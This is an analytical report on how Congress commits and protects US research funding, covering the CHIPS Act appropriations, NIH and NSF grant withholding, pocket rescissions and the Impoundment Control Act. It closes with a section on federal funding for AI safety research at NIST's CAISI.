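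Finally, a target gives supporters an official figure to cite. The Federation of American Scientists published its comparisons of NSF's funding with the act's targets as a resource for "policymakers and advocates" during the 2024 budget negotiations. Supporters can then call a flat budget a broken promise, which may deter some cuts. This argument becomes less persuasive as funding falls further below the target, because a demand to double an agency's budget in one year is easy to dismiss. For 2027, the main coalition of science groups is asking for only a little more than half of what the act authorizes for NSF.

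## Research money appropriated years in advance

The CHIPS and Science Act set funding targets for NSF that appropriators mostly ignored, but it also appropriated $52.7 billion for computer chips. Later Congresses did not have to vote for this money and could stop it only by passing a new law. None has done so, but since 2025 the Commerce Department has cancelled most of the research awards it had made.

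### The schedule

*Frequently Asked Questions* (Sargent, Sutter and Singh 2023) lists what the act appropriated for each purpose and year. The table gives totals of these figures, in millions of dollars.

| Fiscal year | Factories | Research | Defence, international and NSF workforce funds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 19,000 | 5,000 | – | 24,000 |
| 2023 | 5,000 | 2,000 | 525 | 7,525 |
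| 2024 | 5,000 | 1,300 | 525 | 6,825 |
| 2025 | 5,000 | 1,100 | 550 | 6,650 |
| 2026 | 5,000 | 1,600 | 550 | 7,150 |
| 2027 | – | – | 550 | 550 |
| Total | 39,000 | 11,000 | 2,700 | 52,700 |

President Biden signed the act on August 9, 2022, so the first $24 billion became available less than eight weeks before the fiscal year ended. Congress appropriated the other $28.7 billion in advance for later years. The money for factories stays available until Commerce spends it.

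A Senate Commerce Committee summary describes the whole sum as "emergency supplemental appropriations". Because of the emergency label, the money did not count against the regular allocation of the subcommittee that funds both Commerce and NSF. In 2024 Commerce received $6.3 billion this way for factories and research, almost as much as NSF's shortfall that year.

Research received about a fifth of the total. For 2022 the act set aside $2 billion for a National Semiconductor Technology Center, $2.5 billion for advanced packaging (ways of joining several chips closely together) and $500 million for manufacturing institutes and related research. For each later year it provided a single sum for all these programmes and left Commerce to divide it.

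The act also gave NSF $200 million to train semiconductor workers: $25 million in each of the first two years and $50 million in each of the next three. According to the Congressional Research Service, the mandatory money that NSF reports outside its regular budget rose from $204 million in 2024 to an estimated $229 million in 2025. That matches the scheduled $25 million increase, and NSF's regular appropriation did not rise that year. The workforce fund was tiny compared with the $81 billion in funding targets that the act set for NSF over the same five years.

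### Why Congress paid for semiconductors

Congress also authorized semiconductor factory subsidies and research programmes without funding them, in a defence law of January 2021. It took another 19 months to provide the money. Meanwhile, a chip shortage forced makers of cars and medical equipment to cut production.

Sargent and colleagues describe other worries behind the act. The US share of world chip-making capacity had fallen from about 36 percent in 1990 to 10 percent in 2020, and no factory in the country could make the most advanced chips. The Defense Department had relied on a single US-based factory for secure, leading-edge chips for more than a decade. Members of Congress also feared that a war or natural disaster in East Asia would cut off supplies. These problems were easier to call an emergency than a gradual decline in research funding would have been.

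Chip companies could also build elsewhere, in countries that already offered subsidies. A spending target would have been little use to a company deciding where to put a factory that costs billions. GlobalFoundries, a US chipmaker, was reportedly waiting for the act to pass before it submitted construction plans for a second factory in New York State, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026). A hiring study cited in the same report found that chip companies began recruiting in June 2021, when the Senate passed an earlier version of the subsidies. Universities cannot threaten to move in the same way, though individual scientists can.

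Cost alone does not explain the difference. Meeting all five of NSF's targets would have required less than $40 billion beyond a flat budget, compared with $52.7 billion for semiconductors. But the semiconductor money had an end date, whereas a doubled NSF budget would have become the starting point for the agency's 2028 budget. Congress may therefore have seen the science targets as the larger commitment.

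### What happened to the factory money

Commerce announced its first final factory award in September 2024, two years after the act passed. It announced 18 more between the November presidential election and January 17, 2025, three days before President Trump took office. By then 19 companies had awards worth up to $30.7 billion, plus $5.5 billion in loans.

In March 2025 Trump told Congress to "get rid of" the CHIPS Act and use whatever money was left to reduce debt. Congress kept the act and, later that year, raised the related tax credit for chip factories from 25 to 35 percent. As of July 2026 the Congressional Research Service had not found any factory award that Commerce had publicly cancelled or reduced.

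Companies without a signed award did worse. Twelve had only preliminary terms when Trump took office. *Semiconductors* (2026), an audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office, lists final awards for only two of them, Bosch and Powerex, as of mid-July 2026.

Commerce has also used the factory money for purposes further from chip-making. GAO lists $765 million of new direct funding between August 2025 and July 2026. About 70 percent of it went to three companies for mining, metal refining and magnets, and all three gave the government shares in return. Congress had redirected some of the money earlier, in its 2024 appropriations law, which required Commerce to spend $3.5 billion of the $39 billion on secure chips for the military and intelligence agencies.

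Commerce changed even signed awards, amending its agreements with 14 companies and in some cases moving deadlines or dropping requirements to provide childcare. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted federal money to cover 4 percent or less of a project's cost. TSMC and Micron got below 4 percent by promising to invest more of their own money, and Micron received an extra $275 million from Commerce.

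The largest change was to Intel's award of $7.9 billion. In August 2025 the company agreed to give the government 9.9 percent of its shares, then worth $8.9 billion, in exchange for the unpaid part of that award and a separate $3.2 billion award for military chips. The Commerce Department then removed Intel's remaining construction and production milestones. It agreed to treat Intel's six projects as complete once the company had spent as much as the award on eligible costs, which Intel had already done.

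The shares were worth about $44.6 billion by July 15, 2026, so the government has made a large paper profit. But Congress had appropriated the money to get factories built, and Commerce gave up its power to withhold payment if Intel did not finish them. Intel had already postponed the opening of its Ohio factory from 2026 to 2030, though it was still building there in June 2026.

Companies other than Intel still have to reach their milestones before Commerce pays them. By April 2026 Commerce had paid out $13.1 billion, or 42 percent of its direct awards, and well over half of that had gone to Intel. The others had received about 22 percent of their combined awards, and the last milestone is not due until 2033. Most of the factory money therefore still depends on later administrations honouring signed agreements.

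The Commerce Department had awarded 89 percent of its available money for factory subsidies by July 2026. The funding schedule ended with fiscal year 2026, so further subsidies on this scale would need a new appropriation.

### Natcast and the research awards

The research programmes were far less secure. By mid-2026 Commerce had cancelled awards worth $7.8 billion of the $11 billion appropriated for research and had spent only $507 million, about 5 percent.

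Most of the cancelled money was for Natcast, a nonprofit created in 2023 to run the National Semiconductor Technology Center. Natcast had signed up 200 companies and universities and planned three shared facilities where members could design chips and test new ways of making them. Its founders expected it to last for decades and eventually support itself. A former government adviser said that making it independent would keep it "separated from the vagaries of annual government funding" (Zhang, 2025, *Trump Administration Overhauls CHIPS R&D Plans*).

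The Department of Commerce had promised Natcast $7.4 billion in all. The largest part was a long-term award of up to $6.3 billion, which the department signed in the last week of the Biden administration. The agreement required the department to pay Natcast every year and whenever Natcast reached certain milestones, and limited the department's power to end it. Congress had already provided the money, and the agreement was a second commitment device, meant to make a later administration spend it as planned.

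Lutnick objected that the agreement would "tie future administrations' hands", Zhang reports. He also argued that Natcast should never have existed, because the Justice Department had concluded that creating it broke the Government Corporation Control Act. Congress, in the Justice Department's view, had not specifically authorized a corporation to do an agency's work. The Justice Department acknowledged that it had informally suggested the opposite to the Biden administration, but said the earlier reasoning was flawed. In an August 2025 letter, the Department of Commerce (2025) declared the agreement "void ab initio", meaning that it had never had legal force.

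Natcast laid off its staff and closed in September 2025. Commerce recovered most of what it had paid, but $64.1 million had already gone to third parties for costs such as leases.

Congress could have prevented this dispute by authorizing an independent operator in the act, which only told Commerce to establish the centre. But that probably would not have protected the programme. In December 2025 Commerce ended a $285 million award to another nonprofit, Semiconductor Research Corporation, "for convenience", a ground that did not require it to find anything unlawful. Officials told GAO that the award did not fit the administration's priorities. The institute that the award funded closed two months later.

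Three packaging projects with awards of $100 million each also had funding problems. Commerce ended one award in April 2026. It stopped paying another recipient for milestones completed after April 2025, and that recipient stopped work in February 2026. The third recipient had received nothing by July 2026.

NIST's own research survived. By December 2025 the agency had spent about $347 million on 65 projects, mostly to improve the measurements and standards that chip-makers use, and officials plan to continue the 64 still under way. The 65 projects account for more than two-thirds of all the research money spent. Having government scientists do the work gave it some protection, though the administration may simply have objected to it less.

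### How Commerce is using the research money now

The money remained appropriated after the awards were cancelled, so Commerce could offer it to others. In September 2025 it opened a general call for semiconductor research proposals, with particular interest in artificial intelligence, quantum technology and biotechnology. Applicants may have to give the government shares, royalties or some other financial return. Commerce will accept proposals until September 30, 2029, three years after the last year in the act's schedule.

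New awards came slowly at first. By June 2026 Commerce had signed three, worth $900 million, including $500 million for SandboxAQ to develop chip-making materials using AI. In September it signed five more worth up to $775 million, mainly with quantum computing companies, and again took shares in return (Hsiao, 2026, *US finalizes US$775 million in CHIPS quantum awards, with equity attached*). Awards of up to $389 million for four companies working on power semiconductors followed in October (Evertiq, 2026, *US to provide up to $389 million in CHIPS awards*).

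Two more quantum computing companies received final awards in November. Atom Computing's is worth up to $100 million, according to NIST's *Department of Commerce Announces Finalization of CHIPS R&D Award with Atom Computing* (2026). Diraq received its award, worth up to $38 million, on November 24, according to NIST's *Department of Commerce Announces Finalization of CHIPS R&D Award with Diraq* (2026). All these awards total about $2.2 billion, or a fifth of the research appropriation.

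Cytera (2026) supports the new approach. In *US Chips Policy Gains In Intelligence*, he argues that the United States will never be self-sufficient in chips and should put public money into critical bottlenecks. His main example is $874 million in awards proposed in July 2026 for memory, optical links and other technology that AI computing needs.

GAO is concerned about whether the spending meets the law's requirements. In April 2026 Commerce announced that it would run the National Semiconductor Technology Center itself, but a month later it had not yet consulted the Defense Department, the Energy Department or NSF, all of which are supposed to take part. GAO found no detailed plan for meeting the requirements and estimated that the change meant losing at least two years of planning. Commerce agreed to produce a plan. A former Commerce official told Zhang that companies had spent years working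 with Natcast and that many might not take part again.

The advance appropriation has so far kept the $11 billion available for semiconductor research. It did not guarantee money to any particular institution or long-term plan, because Congress let the Commerce Department choose the recipients. This would be a serious weakness for a field that needs stable laboratories and staff, even if every dollar eventually went to research.

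### The public broadcasting rescission

Congress can also take back an advance appropriation before the money becomes available. It did this in July 2025 to the Corporation for Public Broadcasting (CPB), a nonprofit that distributed federal money to local television and radio stations. In 1975, Congress had begun funding CPB two years ahead so that broadcasters could plan beyond the annual budget. CPB had been due to receive $535 million in each of fiscal years 2026 and 2027, according to the American Action Forum.

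In 1967 a commission recommended funding public broadcasting with a tax on television sets, to keep the money independent of annual appropriations. Congress chose appropriations instead, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Public Broadcasting* (2026). A later Congress could have repealed the tax too, but not through the rescission procedure used in 2025, which applies only to appropriated money and similar spending authority.

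On June 3, 2025, Trump asked Congress to cancel both years of CPB's funding, along with about $8 billion that was mostly for foreign aid. A 1974 law allows the administration to withhold money for 45 days while Congress considers such a request. The law also limits Senate debate, so opponents cannot filibuster. The Senate passed the bill 51 to 48 and the House passed it 216 to 213 (Fortune, 2025). The *Rescissions Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025) cancels CPB's two years of money in two short clauses.

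Congress approved CPB's 2027 money in March 2025, in the law that funded the government for the rest of that year, and the same Congress rescinded it four months later.

Supporters of the rescission had to bargain for votes. Senator Mike Rounds of South Dakota backed it after indicating that the White House budget office had agreed to find other money for Native American radio stations, according to Communications Daily's *Rounds Flips, Backs CPB Funding Rescission After OMB Finds Alternative* (2025). But after the bill passed, CPB's supporters needed a new appropriation, which they could not get. On July 31 the Senate Appropriations Committee voted 25 to 3, with most of its Democrats in favour, for a 2026 spending bill with no money for CPB (Communications Daily, *Senate Appropriations Advances FY26 Funding Bill Without CPB Money*, 2025). CPB announced the next day that it was closing, and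 in January 2026 its board voted to dissolve it.

Trump wanted to end the semiconductor programme too, and timing probably helped to save it. Commerce had signed awards for most of the factory money before he took office, whereas CPB's money for 2026 and 2027 was not yet available. Chip companies were also building large factories in several states, while critics had long accused public broadcasters of political bias. CPB's grants supplied about 11 percent of public television's revenue and 6 percent of public radio's. Many stations could therefore survive without them, although some rural ones depended on them heavily.

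Advance funding gave CPB predictable budgets for about 50 years, a good record for a commitment device. It worked while majorities in Congress were willing to leave the money alone, but a very narrow majority was enough to end it.

### Mandatory money for medical research

NIH's mandatory programme for type 1 diabetes research has outlasted many larger funding commitments. According to Sekar, it was still receiving $150 million a year in 2024, about the same as in 2016. The programme continued through changes of President and congressional majority over those years, but inflation reduced what the money could buy.

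The programme's main weakness is that its funding expires unless Congress renews it, sometimes for only a few months. An extension in a 2024 appropriations law ran only to December 31 of that year, three months into fiscal year 2025. The programme's 2025 total fell by $77 million, about half its usual annual funding. Some of this drop may reflect how short extensions divide money between fiscal years. Even so, the programme had to plan research lasting several years around deadlines only months apart.

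The programme is politically easy to renew because it is small and Congress can attach the extension to a law it has to pass anyway. Larger proposals for mandatory research money, including the 2015 Cures bill, have failed.

For fiscal year 2025, President Biden requested $2.69 billion in mandatory funding for pandemic preparedness at NIH, available for five years, in addition to the mandatory money for the Cancer Moonshot. With both funds, the budget for NIH and the health research agency housed within it would have grown by 11.3 percent, compared with 2.8 percent without them.

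Congress adopted neither fund, and the two agencies' combined budget fell by 0.7 percent. Biden had little to lose by asking for mandatory money in a budget request. Members of Congress would have had to pass a separate law to enact it and give up some control over later budgets, for programmes they could already fund through annual appropriations.

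## How the executive branch can hold back enacted research money

Congress did not cut NSF's research account in fiscal year 2026, yet NSF ended the year with more than $1 billion unobligated. The Impoundment Control Act of 1974 forbids most withholding of this kind, but only the Comptroller General clearly has the power to enforce it in court, and the Comptroller General has not sued.

### The Impoundment Control Act

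The Impoundment Control Act gives the President two ways to hold back money, deferral and rescission. Each begins with a special message to Congress stating the amount and the reason, according to the Government Accountability Office's legal decision *Department of Health and Human Services—National Institutes of Health* (2025).

A deferral is a temporary delay in spending. The President may propose one only to provide for contingencies, to save money through greater efficiency, or where another law specifically allows it, so opposing a programme is not a valid reason. The delay must end within the fiscal year, and the agency must still obligate the money before it expires.

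The President can propose a rescission, which asks Congress to cancel the money permanently, for any reason, including policy. The agency can then withhold the money for 45 days of continuous congressional session, according to GAO's *Impoundment Control Act*. If Congress doesn't pass a rescission bill in that time, the agency must release the money, and the President cannot propose cancelling it again. Congress approved a rescission request in 2025, when it ended funding for public broadcasting.

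GAO does not count a delay as impoundment if the agency is taking reasonable steps to spend the money but unavoidably needs more time. It calls this a "programmatic delay". In 2017 the Energy Department held up new awards at its research agency ARPA-E for several months while officials checked whether the awards matched the new administration's priorities. The department had released nearly all the money by the end of the review, and GAO found no violation.

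GAO reviews the President's messages and reports any withholding the President has not disclosed. After a 25-day wait, its head, the Comptroller General, can also sue to have the money released.

### Pocket rescissions

In a "pocket rescission", the President proposes a cancellation so late in the fiscal year that the money expires before the 45 days are up. President Trump did this on August 28, 2025, with $4.9 billion of foreign aid that would expire at the end of September.

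The legal dispute is over how to read one sentence of the Impoundment Control Act, which the Congressional Research Service's *Pocket Rescissions and the Impoundment Control Act* (2025) quotes in full. Under that sentence, money that the President proposes to cancel "shall be made available for obligation" unless Congress passes a rescission bill within 45 days. The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) argues that this allows the executive branch to withhold the money for 45 days and that nothing requires an earlier release. OMB also points out that Congress expressly barred deferrals from running past the end of a fiscal year but did not do so for rescissions.

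GAO replies that an agency cannot make money available after it expires, so the agency must release the money while there is still time to spend it. GAO argues that OMB's reading would let a President undo a spending law without a vote in Congress, much like the line-item veto that the Supreme Court struck down in *Clinton v. City of New York*. The administration answers that the money lapses on the date Congress chose.

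Congress's intentions in 1974 seem clearer than its wording. Protect Democracy's *Pocket Rescissions Explainer* (2025), a critical account by an advocacy group, quotes Senator Sam Ervin, whose committee handled the bill, telling the Senate that both chambers would have to pass a rescission bill before a President could delay one-year money until the year ran out. Supporters of pocket rescissions rely more on their results. The Washington Examiner's *Trump attempts pocket rescission to cut $4.9 billion in foreign aid* reports that Citizens Against Government Waste, which campaigns for lower spending, said lawmakers should welcome any step to cut waste.

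Courts have mostly dealt with who may sue. Nonprofits that receive foreign aid grants challenged the withholding in February 2025. A federal appeals court ruled that they could not enforce the Impoundment Control Act, because Congress had given that job to the Comptroller General. The groups then argued that the withholding violated the appropriations act itself, and on September 3 a district judge ordered the administration to obligate the money.

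On September 26 the Supreme Court let the administration keep withholding about $4 billion, four days before the money expired. In an unsigned order, the Court found that the administration had made a strong argument that outside groups could not sue over the withholding, according to an Associated Press report collected in fedbudgetguy's *Recent Developments on Impoundments, Apportionments, Grants*. The Court did not finally decide whether pocket rescissions are legal.

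Trump used the tactic again in late September 2026, on money that press reports put at between $810 million and $1 billion. Several groups and six states sued. One judge delayed the expiry of $56 million for housing support.

GAO could itself sue to test the law, but it has not. Senator Susan Collins, the Republican who chairs the Senate Appropriations Committee, said in October that GAO's acting head was understandably wary of suing without direct approval from Congress. The White House meanwhile floated OMB's deputy director as a candidate to run GAO. An attempt to ban pocket rescissions permanently had failed in the Senate in January.

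### The cancelled NSF construction money

A President can hold back money without using the Impoundment Control Act if Congress has made the money depend on his agreement. For example, NSF could use its $234 million of emergency construction funding for 2025 only if the President also designated it as emergency spending.

On March 24, 2025, Trump sent Congress a list of the emergency funding he accepted, and NSF's construction money was not on it. He wrote that Congress had "improperly designated" the omitted funding and that he did not agree it was "truly for emergency needs", the Congressional Research Service reports. NSF concluded that it could not spend the money. Congress had no 45-day period to consider the cancellation, and the money would not have become available if Congress had taken no action.

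His objection was partly reasonable, since research construction is rarely an emergency and Congress used the label mainly to avoid the caps. But Congress had provided the same sum for 2024 under the same label, and NSF received it.

### NIH's slowdown in 2025

NIH fell behind in early 2025 for two reasons. First, executive orders against diversity programmes and what the administration called "gender ideology" led it to begin cancelling existing grants. Second, on January 21 the health department told its agencies to stop sending notices to the Federal Register, the government's official journal, unless a presidential appointee had approved them.

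By law, NIH must put each grant application through two rounds of outside review and announce the review meetings in advance. It published no notices of these meetings from January 22 to March 3, so it largely lost the ability to approve new grants, even though the money was in its accounts. Peer review groups whose meetings NIH had to reschedule did not start meeting again until March 24.

Between February and June 2025, NIH obligated 62 percent of what it had in the same months of 2024, a drop of almost $8 billion. On August 5, GAO decided that the health department had violated the Impoundment Control Act. The department had sent Congress no special message, and GAO found no good reason for the pause in funding. GAO also rejected a comparison with ARPA-E, because NIH had ended more than 1,800 grants instead of delaying them.

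The department told GAO that NIH had caught up on its reviews. Sekar finds that by the end of September NIH had also obligated almost all its discretionary money for 2025, including close to 100 percent in every account with a one-year limit. The $8 billion gap in June therefore did not become a loss to research of that size. GAO could still be right, since the act restricts temporary delays as well as permanent ones.

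### Fewer grants from the same budget

NIH spent its budget partly by funding more grants upfront, which means paying the whole cost of a grant, typically for four or five years, from the first year's budget.

As a simplified example, suppose an agency has $400 million a year and makes four-year grants that each cost $500,000 a year. If it pays year by year, $300 million goes to grants already under way, and the remaining $100 million lets it start 200 new ones annually. If it switches entirely to upfront funding, each new grant costs $2 million at once, and the agency still has to finish paying for the old ones.

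| Year | Owed to old grants (millions of dollars) | Left for new grants (millions of dollars) | New grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the switch | 300 | 100 | 200 |
| First year | 300 | 100 | 50 |
| Second year | 200 | 200 | 100 |
| Third year | 100 | 300 | 150 |
| Fourth year | 0 | 400 | 200 |

The agency starts 300 fewer grants during the first three years and then returns to its old rate. The loss falls on researchers who happen to apply during the change.

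NIH switched only partly to upfront funding. The Association of American Medical Colleges' *Tracking Two Years of Change in NIH Funding* (2026) estimates that the share of competitive research project grants with upfront funding rose from 10 percent in 2024 to 25 percent in 2025, and that the amount NIH committed this way rose from $964 million to $2.1 billion. Across all types of grant, the number of competitive awards fell by 19 percent.

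The success rate for research project applications fell from 19 to 13 percent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *NIH Grants Policy Under the Second Trump Administration* (2026). Applications also rose by 13 percent, which alone would have lowered the rate to about 17 percent.

NIH says upfront funding gives it flexibility, because less of each new budget is already promised to old projects. But scientists and politicians told Roll Call (*Budget maneuvers expected to reduce NIH funding opportunities*, 2025) that the change could set NIH up for later budget cuts. With fewer continuing grants to pay for, Congress could cut the budget while interrupting less work.

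An upfront grant is more secure for the researcher who wins it than one funded annually, which is the usual kind. NIH has "no legal obligation" to pay for the later years of an annually funded grant, although in the past it nearly always did. Upfront funding removes that yearly decision, but NIH can still end the grant.

### Terminations and the courts

NIH terminated fewer than six grants before they were due to end between 2012 and January 2025, according to a dissent by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson. By April 2026, the Congressional Research Service had counted 1,392 terminated NIH grants with $539 million still unspent. GAO counted more than 1,800 over a much shorter period, and later reinstatements may explain some of the difference.

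Much of the push to terminate NSF grants came from outside the agency. Federal records show that the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Trump's cost-cutting office, helped initiate terminations across NSF, and indicate that the White House also flagged awards to cut, according to FedScoop's *Records show White House, DOGE involvement in National Science Foundation grant terminations* (2026).

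The administration argues that it had the authority to end these grants and that research spending should reflect its priorities. Congress does leave it a lot of room, because most NIH appropriations are lump sums for broad purposes. NIH can therefore end one project and spend the money on another without withholding anything from research as a whole. So a researcher challenging a cancelled grant needs a different legal argument from the one Congress would need to get its appropriation spent.

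In July 2025 a federal court in Massachusetts accepted such an argument, ruling that NIH had ended grants arbitrarily and unlawfully under the Administrative Procedure Act, which sets standards for agency decisions. In August the Supreme Court allowed nearly $800 million of the cuts to go ahead while the case continued. The majority thought claims for payment under a grant probably belonged in the Court of Federal Claims, which hears money claims against the government. That court might eventually award compensation, but a laboratory that has lost its staff needs the grant restored quickly.

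Researchers' institutions did better in a dispute over indirect costs, the part of a grant that pays for buildings and administration. These costs made up 28 percent of NIH's awards in 2024. In February 2025 NIH tried to limit them to 15 percent of a grant's direct costs, although a provision that Congress renews every year forbids NIH to change its indirect-cost rules. A court blocked the limit, and an appeals court upheld that decision in January 2026.

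### The 2026 spending gap at NSF

In March 2026 the journal *Science* reported that OMB was slowing research money through apportionment, the normally routine step in which it releases appropriated funds to agencies. NIH had also started the fiscal year late because of a 43-day government shutdown, and by the end of November 2025 it had obligated only about 5 percent as much grant money as at the same point in the two previous years. It then caught up again, obligating $6.6 billion in August and its full $35.2 billion grants budget by the end of September.

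NSF did not catch up, obligating $6.4 billion in research funds, down from $8.3 billion in 2025, according to AIP's *The Week of Oct 5, 2026* (2026). It made 6,218 awards, compared with 10,937 two years earlier. The New York Times put the withheld money at $1.4 billion, and OMB estimated in an August document that NSF would carry over $1.7 billion.

NSF can carry this money over because it has two years to spend its research appropriation, though it does not usually carry over so much. A spokesperson said it had kept the money for "agency priorities that are aligned with broader administration initiatives". *Nature* had reported that about $1 billion was for a White House programme called Grand Research Challenges. NSF may still spend the money on science, but on projects the White House prefers. If it has not spent the money by late summer 2027, the President could try a pocket rescission.

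Noam Ross, a co-founder of the grant-tracking project Grant Witness, told AIP that the contrast between NSF and NIH shows the importance of restraints in appropriations bills. The restraints may have helped, but the spending deadline seems to explain the contrast better. Most NIH money expires after one year, and NIH also spent its full budget in 2025, before Congress added the new restraints. NSF had two-year money in 2025 as well, so the longer deadline did not force it to fall behind, but it did allow the administration to delay NSF's spending in 2026.

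### Protective language

Congress included dozens of restraints on the administration in its 2026 spending laws. An OMB spokesperson replied, "None of our executive authorities to control spending were compromised". The table shows how some of the main research provisions have worked.

| Provision | Result in 2026 |
|---|---|
| NIH may not commit more to upfront grants than in 2025 | NIH committed about $1.9 billion to upfront research project grants, slightly less than in 2025 |
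| NIH may not change its rules on indirect costs | The courts' block on the 15 percent limit remained in place |
| No NSF directorate should fall more than 5 percent below its 2024 level | All six older directorates fell further |

The limit on upfront grants probably had an effect. NIH had been well ahead of its 2025 pace for most of the year, but it did not repeat the previous summer's surge. Its competitive awards recovered to 15,680, only 2 percent fewer than in 2024.

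The rule on NSF's directorates was weaker because Congress put it in the explanation accompanying the act. Such directions do not bind an agency unless the appropriation itself incorporates them, as GAO noted in its October 2026 decision *Department of Health and Human Services—Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality*. The explanation also limits the Energy Department's ability to end grants because of changed "agency priorities", according to Zhang's *Multiple science agencies escape Trump's proposed cuts* (2026).

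Another new provision requires the health department to notify Congress when it ends or does not continue an award, but does not prevent the department from doing so.

In May 2026 OMB proposed a rule that would give political appointees the final say over federal research grants, even where expert reviewers disagreed. Thousands of researchers objected, including several Nobel laureates, according to Kovac's *House passes stopgap bill that pauses changes to federal science grant-making process*. In September Congress passed a stopgap law that bars OMB from putting the rule into effect until the law expires on December 11. The law had broad support in both parties, passing the Senate by 90 votes to 6 and the House by 370 to 48.

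The Stand Up for Science Foundation finds that the Senate's 2027 bills would not extend the pause. They would keep indirect cost rates at 2024 levels, making one part of the rule hard to apply. The explanation of the Senate's NSF bill criticizes the administration for ignoring the limit on directorate cuts and sets requirements for releasing funding opportunities on time. The House bill has few such protections. Unless negotiators move the Senate's directions into the text of the law, NSF could disregard them, as it did in 2026.

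### Which appropriations resist withholding

How long money lasts affects the ways an administration can hold it back.

| Time limit | Can a pocket rescission work? | Does a deadline push the agency to spend? |
|---|---|---|
| One year | Yes, late in the year | Yes |
| Two years | Yes, late in the second year | Only in the second year |
| None (no-year money) | No, because the money does not expire | No |

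No-year money is safest from a President who wants to withhold funds until they expire. If the President proposes a rescission and Congress does not approve it within 45 days, the agency has to release the money. But an agency can postpone spending no-year money for years without losing it, and each delay may look like ordinary planning. GAO could still call the delay an impoundment, but there would be no expiry date to make the case urgent. For a programme that needs grants every year, one-year money has the better recent record, despite the risk of a pocket rescission, which the administration has so far not used on NIH's research budget.

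A deadline also does little good if the agency cannot process grants. In 2025 the health department laid off the staff who managed grants at the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, which studies how well medical care works, and the agency's grant-making then fell. GAO found that this was an illegal impoundment. It explained that an agency given a lump sum may choose among permitted uses but may not leave the money unspent. GAO issued the decision on October 7, 2026, more than a year after the fiscal year in question ended.

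GAO has made more than half a dozen such findings since January 2025, and the White House maintains that they do not bind it. Changes to the Impoundment Control Act could make withholding harder. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could bar rescission requests late in the year, or treat the money they cover as obligated so that it does not expire. Congress could also state clearly that grant recipients may sue.

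Without such a change, the most dependable protection is probably a specific prohibition in the appropriation, such as the one on indirect costs. A court can enforce it by blocking a single policy. To order an agency to spend a lump sum, a court would have to decide how fast the agency should have spent it, and the Supreme Court has signalled that researchers may not be allowed to ask for such an order.

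## How the United States funds AI safety research now

In its explanation of the 2026 spending law, Congress told NIST to spend up to $10 million on the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI systems and develops voluntary standards for them. This is the clearest public figure for federal funding of AI safety research. Members of Congress have since proposed authorizing appropriations of as much as $100 million a year for CAISI, but such authorizations did little for NSF.

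### What counts as AI safety research

For budget purposes, AI safety research can mean research that mainly aims to find, measure or reduce the ways in which AI systems fail, escape human control or help people do serious harm. This definition excludes research to make AI more capable, use it in other sciences or train people to work with it, although safety researchers may benefit from all three. The *American Leadership in AI Act* (2026), a House bill from Representative Ted Lieu, has a similar scope. It would have CAISI study the "reliability, robustness, resilience, security, and safety" of AI systems, including how well they withstand unexpected inputs and deliberate attacks.

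Security work is the hardest to classify. CAISI tests whether AI models would help someone make a biological weapon, which is safety research by most definitions. It also works on protecting American models from foreign adversaries, which is closer to ordinary computer security, and on standards that encourage businesses to adopt AI, which may have little to do with safety.

Published figures therefore allow only a rough separation. The table uses NSF's 2026 request, as reported by the Congressional Research Service, and NIST's enacted 2026 amounts, from Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce Justice and Science Bill*.

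| Money for 2026 | Millions of dollars | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| NSF's AI programmes (request) | 655.2 | AI research of all kinds, education, computing and data |
| NIST's AI research and measurement | At least 55 | Ways to measure and test AI systems |
| CAISI, within NIST's sum | Up to 10 | Testing, security, AI adoption and competition with China |

Federal spending on AI safety research is at most $10 million if we count only CAISI, and at least $55 million if we count all of NIST's AI work. NSF would add another $66 million if a tenth of its AI money went to safety. The table also leaves out the Defense and Energy departments, so the total is probably higher.

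Even the $55 million is small compared with the programmes that Congress has tried to protect with special funding arrangements. NIH's mandatory programme for type 1 diabetes research has usually received $150 million a year, and the BRAIN Initiative received $429 million in 2026.

### The centre at NIST

The Biden administration created the centre in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, according to the government technology news site MeriTalk. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave it its present name in June 2025. Congress has never formally authorized it, as FedScoop notes, so a later secretary could rename it again or close it without a change in the law.

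The centre's purpose has changed along with its name. NIST (2026) lists five areas of focus: spreading AI through the US economy, encouraging other countries to adopt American AI, tracking competition with China, supporting secure deployment, and protecting American AI from adversaries. The last two overlap with safety research and the rest mostly do not, although tracking Chinese AI requires measuring what the models can do, and safety researchers need the same measurements.

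The wording of Congress's 2026 instructions does little to protect CAISI's funding. Congress told NIST to spend "no less than" $55 million on AI research and measurement, but "up to" $10 million of that through CAISI, so NIST could spend nothing on the centre without breaking the second instruction. Both instructions appear in the explanation accompanying the law, which has less force than the law itself and is also where Congress put its limit on cuts to NSF's directorates. NIST reports a 2026 funding level of $11.0 million for CAISI, slightly above the ceiling, so some of the money probably comes from elsewhere in NIST's budget.

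President Trump asked for more than twice as much for 2027. The next table compares his request with the enacted 2026 budget and the House committee's 2027 bill, in millions of dollars. The figures for NIST as a whole come from *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026).

| | 2026 law | 2027 request | 2027 House bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Up to 10 | 28 | Up to 15 |
| NIST's laboratory programmes, including CAISI | 844 | 729 | 725 |
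| Earmarks | 663 | 0 | 275 |
| NIST total | 1,847 | 854 | 1,300 |

The request would add $17 million to the centre's $11 million and have it lead US testing of commercial AI systems, including tests for cybersecurity, chemical and biological threats. It would also cut the laboratory programmes as a whole by $115 million, or 14 percent. Throughout, the President's budget moves money from cybersecurity and standards towards AI and quantum research, according to Government Executive's *Cuts hit CISA, NIST and IRS in Trump's FY27 budget* (2026).

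If CAISI's budget grows while NIST's shrinks, the centre could gain less than the increase in its own funding. NIST's Information Technology Laboratory runs a separate AI programme, and a Senate bill would require the centre to work with the laboratories on everything it does. NIST has some freedom to protect this work from cuts. When its laboratory funding fell by $13 million in 2026, it protected emerging technologies and cybersecurity and spread the cut across its other work, according to a March budget update from NIST (2026). Doing the same with a cut nine times as large would be much harder.

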